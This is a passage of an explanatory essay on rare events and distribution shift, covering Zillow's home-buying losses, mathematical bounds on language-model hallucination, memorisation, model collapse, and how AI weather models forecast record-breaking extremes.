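These remain allegations. In September 2025 an appeals court allowed the investors to sue as a group, and on 5 October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to review that decision, according to WLF's *Zillow Group, Inc. v. Jaeger* (2026), a notice from a legal group that had urged the Supreme Court to take the case. Neither court decided whether Zillow had misled anyone.

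If the claim about the extra 7% is right, a house bought at the full markup could have lost 7% even if the algorithm had priced it perfectly, as much as the worst loss Zillow expected per home. But 7% was the maximum markup, and the order does not give an average. The model was also at fault, because its low offers in the spring had given managers a reason to override it. A model that falls behind when prices accelerate is likely to overshoot when they slow down. That error was fairly ordinary, and Zillow could probably have survived it alone. The losses became so large because Zillow bought thousands of houses faster than it could renovate and sell them.

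Unlike Viniar, Barton declined to blame rare, unforeseeable events. He said on the earnings call that Zillow must now expect such volatility and that a larger business would need too much equity capital to withstand it (quoted in Fortune, 2021). The write-down was also a forecast, and apparently too pessimistic. In February 2022, Zillow told shareholders that it was selling the remaining houses faster and on better terms than it had expected (Zillow Group, 2022).

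## Language models and rarely mentioned facts

Zillow lost money partly because the housing market changed, but a language model can make errors even about a world that has stayed the same, especially about facts that its training text rarely mentions. Language models are neural networks trained to predict the next word in very large collections of text. Large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong. However, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, gave three different wrong dates in three attempts at Adam Kalai's birthday, although the question asked for a date only if the model knew it. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

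### Zipf's law

Words such as "the" are useful in almost any sentence, whereas "papaya" is useful only when the subject is fruit. In most large collections of text, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. The second most common word appears half as often as the most common, and the hundredth appears a hundredth as often. This is Zipf's law:

count of the word at rank r ≈ (count of the top word) / r.

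If the most common word in a text appears 60,000 times, and each word's count is 60,000 divided by its rank, rounded down, the text has 60,000 different words and is about 670,000 words long. Half of the different words (ranks 30,001 to 60,000) appear once, and another sixth (ranks 20,001 to 30,000) appear twice. The ten most common words make up 26% of the text, and the 30,000 words that appear once make up 4.5%.

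*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counts mentions of 215 countries and territories in the training text of OLMo-2, an open language model. A few, such as the United States and France, appear very often, but most appear far less. Larger countries also tend to get more mentions, with a correlation of 0.62 on logarithmic scales. A model could therefore often identify the larger of two countries by choosing the one with more mentions. This would probably fail for France and Kazakhstan, because Kazakhstan is larger in area but likely has fewer mentions.

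### Estimating what the data lack

Suppose a dataset contains n mentions of facts, drawn independently from one distribution, and someone draws one more. The order of the draws is arbitrary, so the extra mention is equally likely to be any of the n + 1. Its fact is new exactly when that fact appears only once among all n + 1 mentions. The chance of a new fact is therefore the expected share of mentions whose fact appears only once. When n is large, one extra mention hardly changes this share, so

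missing mass ≈ N₁ / n,

where N₁ is the number of facts that appear exactly once. This is the Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. If 20,000 of 100,000 mentions are of facts that appear once, about 20% of future mentions will concern facts that are absent from the data.

The future mentions come from the same distribution as the old ones, so there is no distribution shift. This is like the camera in the town where it snows once in twenty years, except that here the dataset shows roughly how much is missing, but not what is missing.

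The missing mass shrinks only slowly as a text gets longer. If Zipf's law continued to hold in a text 12 times as long as the one above, the words that appear once would still make up 3.7% of it.

### A lower bound on hallucination

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, used the missing mass to derive a minimum rate of hallucination. Their result applies to models after pretraining, when they have learned to predict text but developers have not yet adjusted their behaviour in post-training. It covers arbitrary facts that nobody could work out from other facts, such as what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday.

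The main condition is calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days when she predicts a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, a language model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability appear, on average, with that same frequency in real text.

Take the dataset in which 20% of future mentions are new. A calibrated model must also generate new statements about 20% of the time. If nothing in the training data separates true new statements from false ones, and there are far more false ones, then nearly all the new statements it generates are false. A model that only repeated its training text would avoid these errors, but it would give zero probability to statements that make up 20% of future text, so its miscalibration would be at least 20%. In the simplest version of the result, with probability at least 99%,

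hallucination rate ≥ N₁/n − miscalibration − 300 · (true statements / false statements) − 7/√n.

For n = 100,000, the last term is 2.2 percentage points. If the ratio of true to false statements is negligible, a perfectly calibrated model hallucinates at least 17.8% of the time.

Kalai and Vempala assume that documents come independently from an unchanging distribution, that each contains at most one fact, and that none contains an error. They also assume that false statements vastly outnumber true ones and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. *Innovation* (2026) points out that "fact" here means only what the document distribution can produce. A model trained on Wikipedia therefore counts as hallucinating whenever it generates a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one.

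The assumption that the training text contains no errors makes the result stronger, since any errors in the text would probably add to the model's own. The assumption about unseen statements is more questionable. If somebody eats the same lunch every day, a model can predict Tuesday's lunch without a record of it.

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that the assumption leaves almost no room for scientific discovery, because a discovery is a true statement that is absent from the training data. They assume instead that there is a set of plausible candidates, each with a probability between α and β of being true. The ratio of expected discoveries to expected hallucinations among these candidates then lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If each candidate is as likely to be true as false, the expected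 numbers are equal. When Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models to propose chemical formulas and DNA changes, training sets with more facts that appeared only once led to more discoveries.

### From judging statements to generating them

Kalai and colleagues extended the bound to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". They start from an easier task, judging whether a statement is valid. Half of the test statements are valid ones, drawn at their natural frequencies, and the other half are errors picked at random. Any language model can do this task by accepting the statements to which it gives a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors.

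Suppose that this judge accepts 10% of the errors and rejects 20% of the valid text. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/E, so together the model generates them more than 10% of the time. If the model is calibrated, it also generates statements below the threshold 20% of the time, matching their share of real text. At most V/E of that can go to valid statements, because there are only V of them and each gets at most 1/E. The rest goes to errors. The model's error rate is therefore at least 30% − V/E, and 30% is twice the judge's average error rate of 15%. In general,

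error rate ≥ 2 · misjudgement rate − V/E − δ,

where δ measures the model's miscalibration at the threshold. Judging is hard when there is no pattern to learn, as with birthdays, for which there are 364 wrong dates for every right one.

For arbitrary facts, let s be the share of N training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer. With probability at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

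where E is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With 100 million examples about birthdays and s = 20%, this gives 20% − 0.5% − 1.5% = 18% for a calibrated model. With 100,000 examples, the third term alone would be 33% and the bound would be useless. For large datasets it is nearly exact, since Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is at most slightly above s.

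They expect pretrained models to have a small δ. If a model gave too much probability to all the statements above the threshold, scaling those probabilities down would improve its predictions, and training pushes models toward such improvements. In OpenAI's tests on multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after post-training.

The bound doesn't explain hallucinations about the capitals of countries, which appear many times in the training text, or about arithmetic, whose rules a model can learn. Kalai and Vempala add that even an obscure research article usually appears on several websites, so the missing mass for article titles should be low. Models have still invented many references, perhaps because their limited capacity must hold many other kinds of information.

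### Abstaining and looking things up

A program that answered questions from a database, used a calculator for arithmetic and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. This is consistent with the bound because δ is large for such a program, which abstains far more often than its training text does. Kalai and colleagues therefore say hallucinations are inevitable only for models that have not gone through post-training.

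Looking facts up also helps. A database built only from the training text could supply facts that appeared there several times but that the model failed to retain, and a web search can supply facts that the training text never contained. If a search finds nothing, the model must still guess or abstain.

Most tests reward guessing. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. An answer with probability q of being right has an expected score of q − (1 − q)L, which is positive only if

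q > L / (1 + L).

Most tests don't penalize wrong answers (L = 0), so even guessing a birthday at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, improves the expected score. With a penalty of L = 3, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested such penalties on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. They included the scoring rule in each question. With L = 3 or L = 9, all four models scored below zero, which is worse than replying "I don't know" every time. The researchers also had each model answer twice and abstain if its answers disagreed. This reduced errors but also lowered ordinary accuracy, so a developer seeking a high accuracy score would have had reason not to use it.

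*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the original bound by controlling how often facts appeared in training. Miao and Kearns trained bigram models, which predict each word from the one before, on 10,000 statements about films. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to 50%. The hallucination rate stayed below 100% because miscalibration also increased.

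They then deliberately made models more miscalibrated. Near the end of training a small network on invented biographies, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times, which made the model more confident about those examples and less likely to generate doubtful statements. Hallucinations fell by about 40%, although accuracy on direct questions stopped improving. The same late repetition increased hallucinations in two GPT-2 models, and repetition at the start reduced them by only 8 to 10%. Repetition may also make a model mention the repeated facts too often.

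### Accuracy and the number of mentions

The theory concerns facts that appear once or never in the training data, but accuracy keeps improving with further mentions. Kandpal and colleagues showed this in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022). They used software to identify the people, places and things named in five training collections, 2.1 terabytes of text in all, and counted the documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer. Models answered more accurately when there were more such documents.

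Later work has confirmed the relationship between frequency and accuracy, but found that its strength depends on how frequency is measured. Many things have several names, and *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) compares how often a thing is mentioned under any of its names with how often the name used in the question appears. Both predicted the accuracy of Pythia-12B, an open model, but the total across all names predicted it better. Mentions of a person under one name therefore seem to help the model answer questions that use another.

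*LMEnt* (2025) tracks which facts models learned and forgot during training and concludes that a fact's frequency alone does not determine whether a model learns or forgets it. When the fact first appears in training may also matter.

Models that continue training on new documents have the same trouble with rare subjects. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) found that how often a subject appeared in the original training text best predicted whether a model learned updated facts about it. Even for common subjects, accuracy rose briefly and then fell. A small Llama model trained on the documents for 100 passes got better at predicting their text until the improvement levelled off, but its recall of the facts peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed. A developer who tracked only the prediction score would have missed the collapse.

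### Memorising single examples

The rule that memorised every training papaya was useless on new ones. However, Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) that on long-tailed data, a model must memorise some examples to come close to the best possible accuracy. By his definition, a model memorises an example's label if it predicts that label when trained on the full dataset but probably would not if trained without that example.

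Suppose a collection of animal photographs contains one hairless cat. The picture may be an oddity that will never recur, or the only example so far of a kind that will keep appearing, and the data aren't enough to tell which. Memorising the label does little harm if the picture is an oddity, because similar pictures will rarely or never appear, whereas ignoring it reduces accuracy every time another hairless cat appears.

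The Good-Turing argument shows how much accuracy is at stake. If one draws an extra mention as before, its fact appears exactly once among the other mentions when it appears twice in total. Each such fact accounts for two mentions, so

probability of facts seen exactly once ≈ 2 · N₂ / n,

where N₂ is the number of facts that appear exactly twice. If the dataset of 100,000 mentions contains 7,000 of these, about 14% of future mentions concern facts that it contains exactly once. A model that ignored single examples would have to guess on that 14% as well as on the 20% that it never encountered.

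Feldman and Zhang tested the theory on image classifiers in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020). They estimated how much each training image changed a network's predictions for that image and for each test image. Some memorised images were outliers or had wrong labels, but others significantly improved accuracy on similar-looking test images. Feldman and Zhang infer that anything that limits memorisation, such as compressing a network, will reduce accuracy more for groups that are rare in the data.

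Useful memorised examples are hard to separate from the rest. The survey *SoK* (2023) notes that during training a mislabelled picture is statistically indistinguishable from the only picture of a rare group, and that some memorised examples have no significant effect on any test example. Another survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), says it is unclear how far the theory applies to ordinary datasets.

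Memorised examples may also help with combinations that never occurred in training. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, studied a linear model, in which every feature adds a fixed amount to the answer. Suppose an example has an answer of 10, and its common features add 7. Its one rare feature must then add 3. If another example shows that a second rare feature adds 5, the model can add 8 for the pair without having seen them together. When the answers contain random noise with variance σ², each rare feature's value is estimated from one noisy answer. Zhou and colleagues proved that the expected squared error for a combination of t such features is at most about σ²t.

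The researchers then trained neural networks to add three handwritten digits, with 9 appearing least often. A network that processed each digit separately before combining the results was accurate on combinations absent from training. A network that processed all three as one image did much worse. The researchers also added characters from other alphabets, each of which appeared exactly once in training. Networks that processed images separately could handle pairs of these characters, but only if they had memorised the training data. Because the successful networks were designed to process images separately, the experiment gives less reason to expect similar results from a network that must learn to do this itself.

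### Rare words and the Adam optimiser

A model can also fail to learn a word or fact in its training data because training stops too soon. Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to how much a small change in that weight would reduce the average loss. A word that makes up one millionth of the text contributes one millionth of that average, so the weights that matter only for this word barely move at each step. In the simplest case, where every word has its own weights, a word that is 1,000 times rarer takes 1,000 times as many steps to learn equally well.

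Most developers train language models with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. If one weight has a steady gradient of 0.1 and another has 0.0001, gradient descent moves the first 1,000 times as far, but Adam moves both about equally. Sign descent, a simpler method, has the same effect because it uses only the sign of each gradient.

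Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) found in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* that, under gradient descent, the loss on rare words fell more slowly than the loss on common words. Adam was less sensitive to this problem. "Heavy-tailed" here refers to the many rare words in text. They reproduced the effect in image classifiers and linear models, which suggests that uneven frequencies cause it rather than something specific to language. They also proved that, in a simplified continuous version of training, gradient descent converges slowly on rare classes and sign descent does not.

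### Training on model-generated text

Web pages increasingly contain text written by language models, and developers may use those pages to train new models. Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that repeated training on generated data makes the tails of the original distribution disappear, a process known as model collapse. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) analyses a version in which each model trains only on the previous model's output.

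Rare facts can disappear even if no model ever makes an error. Suppose each model reproduces the frequencies in its training text perfectly and generates a new text of the same length. A fact mentioned once in the old text has an expected count of one in the new text, and the chance that it does not appear at all is

(1 − 1/n)ⁿ ≈ e⁻¹ ≈ 37%.

Once a fact is gone, no later model can recover it. After five generations, the chance of loss is about 73% for a fact that started with one mention, compared with about 4% for a fact that started with ten. Developers speed up the loss when they make their models favour likely words. Each new training text comes from a distribution with a shorter tail than the one people wrote from, so this is a distribution shift, unlike the missing mass in the original text.

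*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) proposes that developers keep the real data and add generated data to it. A fact mentioned only once then stays in the collection, whatever later models generate. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), replacing data and accumulating it can lead to very different results, but even accumulation prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 argument by Schaeffer and colleagues that the severe forms of collapse depend on strong assumptions and that collapse may be milder in realistic training.

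A rare fact can become rarer in the training data even if developers keep all the original text. If they add nine generated texts, each as long as the original, and none mentions the fact, its share of the training data falls to a tenth of what it was.

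## Weather models and record-breaking extremes

A weather model may have to forecast a storm or heatwave stronger than any in its training data, whereas the facts a language model gets wrong are rare but mostly similar in kind to those it gets right. Since 2022, AI weather models have matched or beaten the best conventional forecasts on most standard scores. Researchers still disagree about whether the models can forecast records, partly because a record for one place may be ordinary weather somewhere else.

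### Learning from reconstructed weather

Conventional forecasts come from physics-based models. These models divide the atmosphere into boxes, start from an estimate of the current conditions in each, and solve equations for the movement, heat and moisture of the air in small time steps. They have to approximate processes smaller than a box, such as single thunderclouds, and those approximations can be wrong. But the equations stay the same when the temperature passes the highest value ever measured.

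AI weather models learn from examples how weather develops. Most train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which combines old observations with a physics-based model to fill in places where nobody took measurements. FourCastNet, an early AI model, takes 20 atmospheric variables across the globe and predicts their values six hours later. It was trained on about 54,000 snapshots from 1979 to 2015. For a five-day forecast, it makes 20 predictions in a row, using each one as the input for the next.

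Once trained, AI weather models run at least 10,000 times faster than physics-based ones. Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution forecast, on 90% of 1,380 measures, according to a review by Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*. AI models still depend on physics-based models, which supply their training data and, generally, the starting conditions for each forecast (*Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate*, 2026).

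### Training without strong cyclones

The most direct way to test whether a model can extrapolate is to remove the strongest events from its training data. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with FourCastNet. Tropical cyclones range from Category 1 to Category 5, and stronger storms have lower air pressure at the centre. They deleted every snapshot in which the pressure fell below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics. This removed a quarter of the data and, roughly, every storm of Category 3 or above. For comparison, they made a second dataset of the same size by deleting snapshots at random while keeping the strong storms.

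The researchers trained five copies of the model on each dataset and tested them on the 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that fell below 970 hPa in ERA5, which they counted as Category 5. One was Hurricane Lee in 2023. Almost all forecasts from the models trained with strong storms predicted that Lee would fall below 970 hPa, though about a day late. Every forecast from the models trained without strong storms predicted that Lee would weaken at first and stay above 980 hPa for all five days, so anyone relying on those forecasts would have prepared for a moderate Category 3 storm.

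The other storms gave the same result. When a forecast began after a storm's pressure had fallen below 988 hPa, the model weakened the storm, back towards the range of its training data. A few runs did reach 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down.

The usual scores did not reveal this. The model trained without strong storms did about as well as the others on global weather, cyclone paths and the strength of weaker cyclones. Giving strong storms more weight in training would not have helped, because none were left in its training data.

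In a real cyclone, wind speed and air pressure are in a known balance, except near the ground. Within about 200 km of the centre, the forecasts broke this balance whether or not the model had trained on strong storms, so a lack of physical realism doesn't explain the failure either.

### Strong storms from another ocean

The model trained without strong tropical cyclones still had many pressures below 988 hPa in its training data, because winter storms at higher latitudes often reach them. These storms didn't help it forecast strong tropical cyclones. Winter storms draw their energy from temperature differences between air masses, whereas tropical cyclones draw theirs from condensing water vapour, so the same low pressure occurs with different winds.

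Sun and colleagues also trained versions on data that excluded strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. When tested on Category 5 storms in that basin, these versions forecast that every storm would intensify, and they predicted pressures well below 970 hPa for many of them. For three of the 13 western Pacific storms, the version trained without strong cyclones from that basin did about as well as the model trained on the full dataset. It may have done worse on the others because it had fewer strong cyclones to learn from, since the western Pacific accounted for about half of those in the data.

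FourCastNet could therefore apply what it had learned about strong cyclones in one ocean to another, but it could not extrapolate from weak cyclones to strong ones. Similarly, CLIP did much better on a sketch of a dog if it had trained on other sketches.

In April 2024, a storm brought Dubai roughly twice the highest rainfall in the region's training data. Messori and colleagues describe a follow-up study by Sun's group, which found that GraphCast and ECMWF's own AI model forecast the storm up to eight days ahead. Sun's group attributes this success to similar storms elsewhere in the training data, an effect it calls translocation. This explanation fits the experiment with the two oceans, but the evidence is weaker because nobody had removed the similar storms from the training data to see whether the forecast would fail.

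### Record heat, cold and wind

In April 2026, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues published a much broader test, *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They divided the world's land, except Antarctica, into 244,450 grid cells and found each cell's highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind for each calendar month over 1979 to 2017. Any value in 2020 that went beyond these counted as a record. Counting each cell and time separately, they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

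In an unchanged climate, heat and cold records should be about equally common. The excess of heat records mostly reflects warming, which is a distribution shift. Many cold records are probably just events too rare to have appeared in a 39-year sample.

Zhang and colleagues compared HRES with three AI models: GraphCast, Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Fudan University's FuXi. Across all weather in 2020, the AI models usually had smaller errors than HRES, except for Pangu-Weather on temperature. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES did better than all three at nearly every lead time (how far ahead the forecast is made). Its advantage was largest in the first few days. The results for 2018 were similar.

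The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated their intensity. Their errors grew almost in proportion to how far the weather exceeded the old record. A forecast capped at the old record would show the same pattern, because each further degree of heat would add a degree of error. Zhang and colleagues concluded that AI forecasts have a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. KIT (2026) quotes Zhang's co-author Sebastian Engelke as saying that for the most extreme events "physics-based models remain indispensable".

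### The average of possible futures

Two replies in October 2026 both started from what the three AI models learn to predict. The atmosphere is chaotic, so tiny differences in today's weather can lead to very different weather next week. When a model gives a single forecast, the usual training method makes it predict the average of these possible outcomes.

Suppose that next Tuesday's temperature is equally likely to be 36 or 44 degrees. If a model forecasts f, its expected squared error is

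½ · (f − 36)² + ½ · (f − 44)² = (f − 40)² + 16.

A forecast of 40 degrees gives the smallest expected squared error, although the temperature will not be 40. If the old record is 42, the model never forecasts a record, even though there is a 50% chance of one. More training data would not change this, because 40 is already the best forecast by that measure.

If we keep only the days that broke the record, the forecast is 4 degrees too low on every one of them, and the days when it was 4 degrees too high are no longer in the sample. A forecaster who predicted 44 every day would look perfect. Judging forecasts only on extreme outcomes rewards people who forecast extremes too often, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. If the test keeps only days that beat the record by larger margins, even the best possible average will fall further short. The growing errors that Zhang and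 colleagues found are therefore not, on their own, evidence of a cap.

But averaging doesn't explain why HRES had the smaller errors. HRES is a single run of a physics-based model, so it produces one possible future instead of an average. If that future were drawn at random, HRES would be right on half of the days that reached 44 and 8 degrees too low on the other half. On those record days, its root mean square error, the measure Zhang and colleagues used, would be √(½ × 8²) ≈ 5.7 degrees, compared with only 4 for the average.

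HRES must therefore have had some other advantage, or the AI models must have done worse than a good average. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, found that on record days HRES predicted higher temperatures than the average of ECMWF's other physics-based runs in more than 80% of cases. They attribute this to HRES being a single run rather than an average, but a randomly chosen run would be warmer than the average only about half the time. The HRES forecasts may have contained real information about the coming heat, or HRES may run warmer than the others in places where records were broken.

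To address the forecaster's dilemma, Zhang and colleagues also compared HRES with a version of GraphCast on cases where both had forecast a record, so the cases were chosen by forecast rather than outcome. HRES still performed better, though on far fewer events.

### Scores that count every day

A fairer test uses probabilistic forecasts. Many newer AI models produce an ensemble, a set of perhaps 50 forecasts for the same day. If 10 of the 50 exceed the old record, the forecast chance of a new record is 20%. ECMWF has long run a physics-based ensemble.

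A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe. The simplest is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. To judge how extreme the event was as well, researchers use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Its threshold-weighted version counts only the part above a chosen value u, here the old record:

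score = ∫ from u to ∞ of [ F(z) − 1(x ≤ z) ]² dz,

where F(z) is the forecast probability of a temperature no higher than z, and 1(x ≤ z) equals 1 if the actual temperature x is no higher than z and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better.

The table applies this formula to the example, with u = 42.

| Forecast | Score if it reaches 44 | Score if it reaches 36 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 40 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
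| Always 44 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 36 or 44, with 50% each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The forecaster who always predicts 44 no longer gets the best score, because false alarms now count against the forecast. The threshold comes from old data, so nobody selects days by their outcome. A forecaster who reports what they actually expect gets the best average score, even though always predicting 44 scores better on every record day.

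### AI ensembles on record-breaking weather

Wessel and colleagues used such scores to compare two AI ensembles from Google, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. They looked at heat over land in 2022. Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of the heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was also 24% better than the physics-based ensemble's.

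A simple statistical correction closed part of that gap. The members of the physics-based ensemble tend to be too similar to one another near the ground, and weather services routinely correct for this. Wessel and colleagues fitted such a correction to forecasts from 2018 and 2019, and the corrected ensemble missed only 9 to 16% of the records, as few as WeatherNext 2. The correction also improved the ensemble's Brier score by 14%, but this did not fully close the gap on that measure.

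*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind in the same year. Two days ahead, all four had better threshold-weighted scores than the physics-based ensemble, by 18 to 34% for heat records and 34 to 41% for cold records. Ten days ahead, the advantage shrank to 2 to 10% for heat and 9 to 17% for cold.

The results for wind were less consistent. Two days ahead, three of the four AI ensembles were 16 to 19% better than the physics-based one, while the fourth, a small version of GenCast, was 29% worse. At ten days, two of the three lost their advantage on winds that beat the old record by a wide margin. WeatherNext 2 forecast such winds about five times as often as they occurred.

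A better score does not necessarily mean a better forecast of the records that happen. Two days ahead, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement on heat records came from giving a lower probability of a record on days when none occurred. Avoiding false alarms is useful, but it is little evidence that a model will warn of the next great heatwave. The cold results are stronger evidence, because all four AI ensembles improved on the cases that occurred when cold beat the record by at least two local standard deviations. For heat beyond the same margin, the researchers had only 28 cases, some of them probably from the same heatwave.

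### Disagreement about past weather

Nobody has an exact temperature measurement for every grid cell, so researchers check forecasts against a reconstruction. The main options are ERA5 and the starting conditions of HRES, which ECMWF estimates from current observations. The choice can change which model scores best, both for average weather and for record-breaking extremes.

Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 for 2022 and 795,818 in the HRES data, but only 317,268 appeared in both. WeatherNext 2 clearly beat the physics-based ensemble when they used the HRES data, but not consistently when they used ERA5. When they used measurements from 5,778 weather stations, WeatherNext 2 again did better on records, by 10% at three days and 19% at three and a half days. But WeatherNext 2 and GenCast still missed about half of the station records, compared with 62 to 63% for the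 physics-based ensemble, a much smaller gap than in the headline figures.

Zhang and colleagues followed the common practice of checking each model against its own kind of data (ERA5 for the AI models and the HRES data for HRES). Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid, using the same reference for every model. In two-day forecasts of heat and cold records in ERA5, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES when ERA5 was the reference, but HRES had the smallest errors when the HRES data was the reference. For wind records, HRES had the smallest errors with either reference.

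The temperature finding undermines the claim that AI models are generally worse at forecasting record heat and cold, but it doesn't show that they are generally better. HRES's advantage on wind is harder to dismiss, although the AI models did better against ERA5 when the comparison included only wind records that both models had forecast.

### Cyclone paths and peak winds

In a third study from October 2026, *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) collected 178 tropical cyclones and compared AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. They could score the forecast paths of 41 storms from 2025. For about 90% of these, FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, gave a higher probability to the storm's actual positions than ECMWF's ensemble did.

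Its peak winds were still too weak at short and intermediate lead times, as were GenCast's. The physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference. A cyclone mostly follows large-scale winds, which are not rare, so a model can forecast the path well without having learned much about extreme intensity.

The weak winds may come from the training data rather than from a failure to extrapolate. ERA5 underestimates the peak winds of cyclones, so even a model that had learned it perfectly would forecast cyclones that were too weak. Developers trained both AI models on ERA5 and then adjusted them with newer HRES data, but the range of intensities in their forecasts stayed close to ERA5's.

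### Whether a local record is new to the model

On 19 July 2022, temperatures in London, Paris and Brussels were all above their local records for 1979 to 2017. But an AI model trained on the whole globe has many hotter days from Spain or North Africa in its data. Many models also rescale each variable by its global average and spread, so London's rescaled temperature was not unusual. The wind pattern that brought the heat may or may not have had a close match elsewhere. The winter storms in Sun's experiment showed that a model can still forecast poorly when a value is familiar but the weather behind it is different.

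Zhang and colleagues call any value beyond the local range out-of-distribution. Dubai's rain was out-of-distribution by that definition, yet two AI models forecast it. A new local record may therefore lie well within the training distribution as a whole. The atmosphere can also be in an unfamiliar state without breaking any record.

The training dates complicate the matter further. Zhang and colleagues defined records against a 1979 to 2017 baseline, but the GraphCast model that produced the 2020 forecasts was trained on data up to 2019, which may have included values as extreme as some of those counted as new. Wessel and colleagues used the same baseline for their test on 2022, although WeatherNext 2 was trained on data through 2021. Van Velthoven and colleagues avoided this problem by extending the baseline to 2021.

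Zhang's study also tested an operational version of GraphCast that its developers had fine-tuned on HRES data from 2016 to 2021, which includes the test year 2020. HRES forecast the 2020 records better than this version too. This fits the replies, because a failure to extrapolate can't fully explain why a model does worse on weather from its own training period.

However, the replies do not answer Sun and colleagues' experiment, which compared versions of one model that differed only in their training data. Any pull towards the average affected every version, but the model forecast Category 5 pressures only when its training data included strong storms. Wessel and colleagues accept that AI models may have trouble extrapolating and recommend more experiments of this kind. None of the three October studies retrained a model without the events used to test it.

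The experiment tested only one early model, which gives single forecasts, and it required a jump from Category 2 to Category 5, a much larger step than beating a temperature record by half a degree. According to Physics World, Zhang's group is now testing probabilistic AI models in the same way as the older ones, but these tests will again use local records.

A rainfall model called StormGen gives some reason to think that newer methods can go further. Its developers set a boundary based on extreme combinations of duration and intensity, and removed all 96 storms beyond it from training, including Hurricane Harvey (*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, 2026). The model still produced many storms beyond the boundary. But the developers started each run with the real storm's early rainfall and told the model to produce an extreme storm, while a forecaster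 doesn't know in advance whether one is coming. Some of the removed storms may also have had durations and intensities that each appeared in training, so that only the combination was new.

### Rain and heavy tails

Temperature does not have a heavy tail. When Wessel and colleagues corrected the physics-based ensemble with a normal distribution, records occurred only 72% as often as the corrected forecasts implied, so even a normal curve seems to overestimate the probability of record heat. Wind speeds at a fixed place usually have light tails as well, but hydrologists often describe daily rainfall extremes with a moderately heavy tail.

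This affects how far a new record can exceed the old one. The 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave was remarkable because it beat national records by several degrees. Dubai's rain was double the old maximum. If rainfall at some place followed a power law with a tail exponent of 5, 1 in 32 (2⁵) new records would be at least twice the old one, however high the old one was.

The dispute over records has not yet covered rainfall. Zhang and colleagues excluded it because ERA5's rainfall data has large regional errors, and neither reply evaluated it. The available evidence comes from narrower studies. For the Indian monsoon, *MAUSAM* (2025) reports that all the AI models it assessed produced too few days with more than 50 mm of rain and too much light and moderate rain. In July 2021, rain in the Chinese province of Henan broke the national hourly record. Messori and colleagues report that GraphCast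 predicted the rain's location better than HRES a few days ahead, but underestimated the total even in a forecast started as the event began.

### Combining AI with physics

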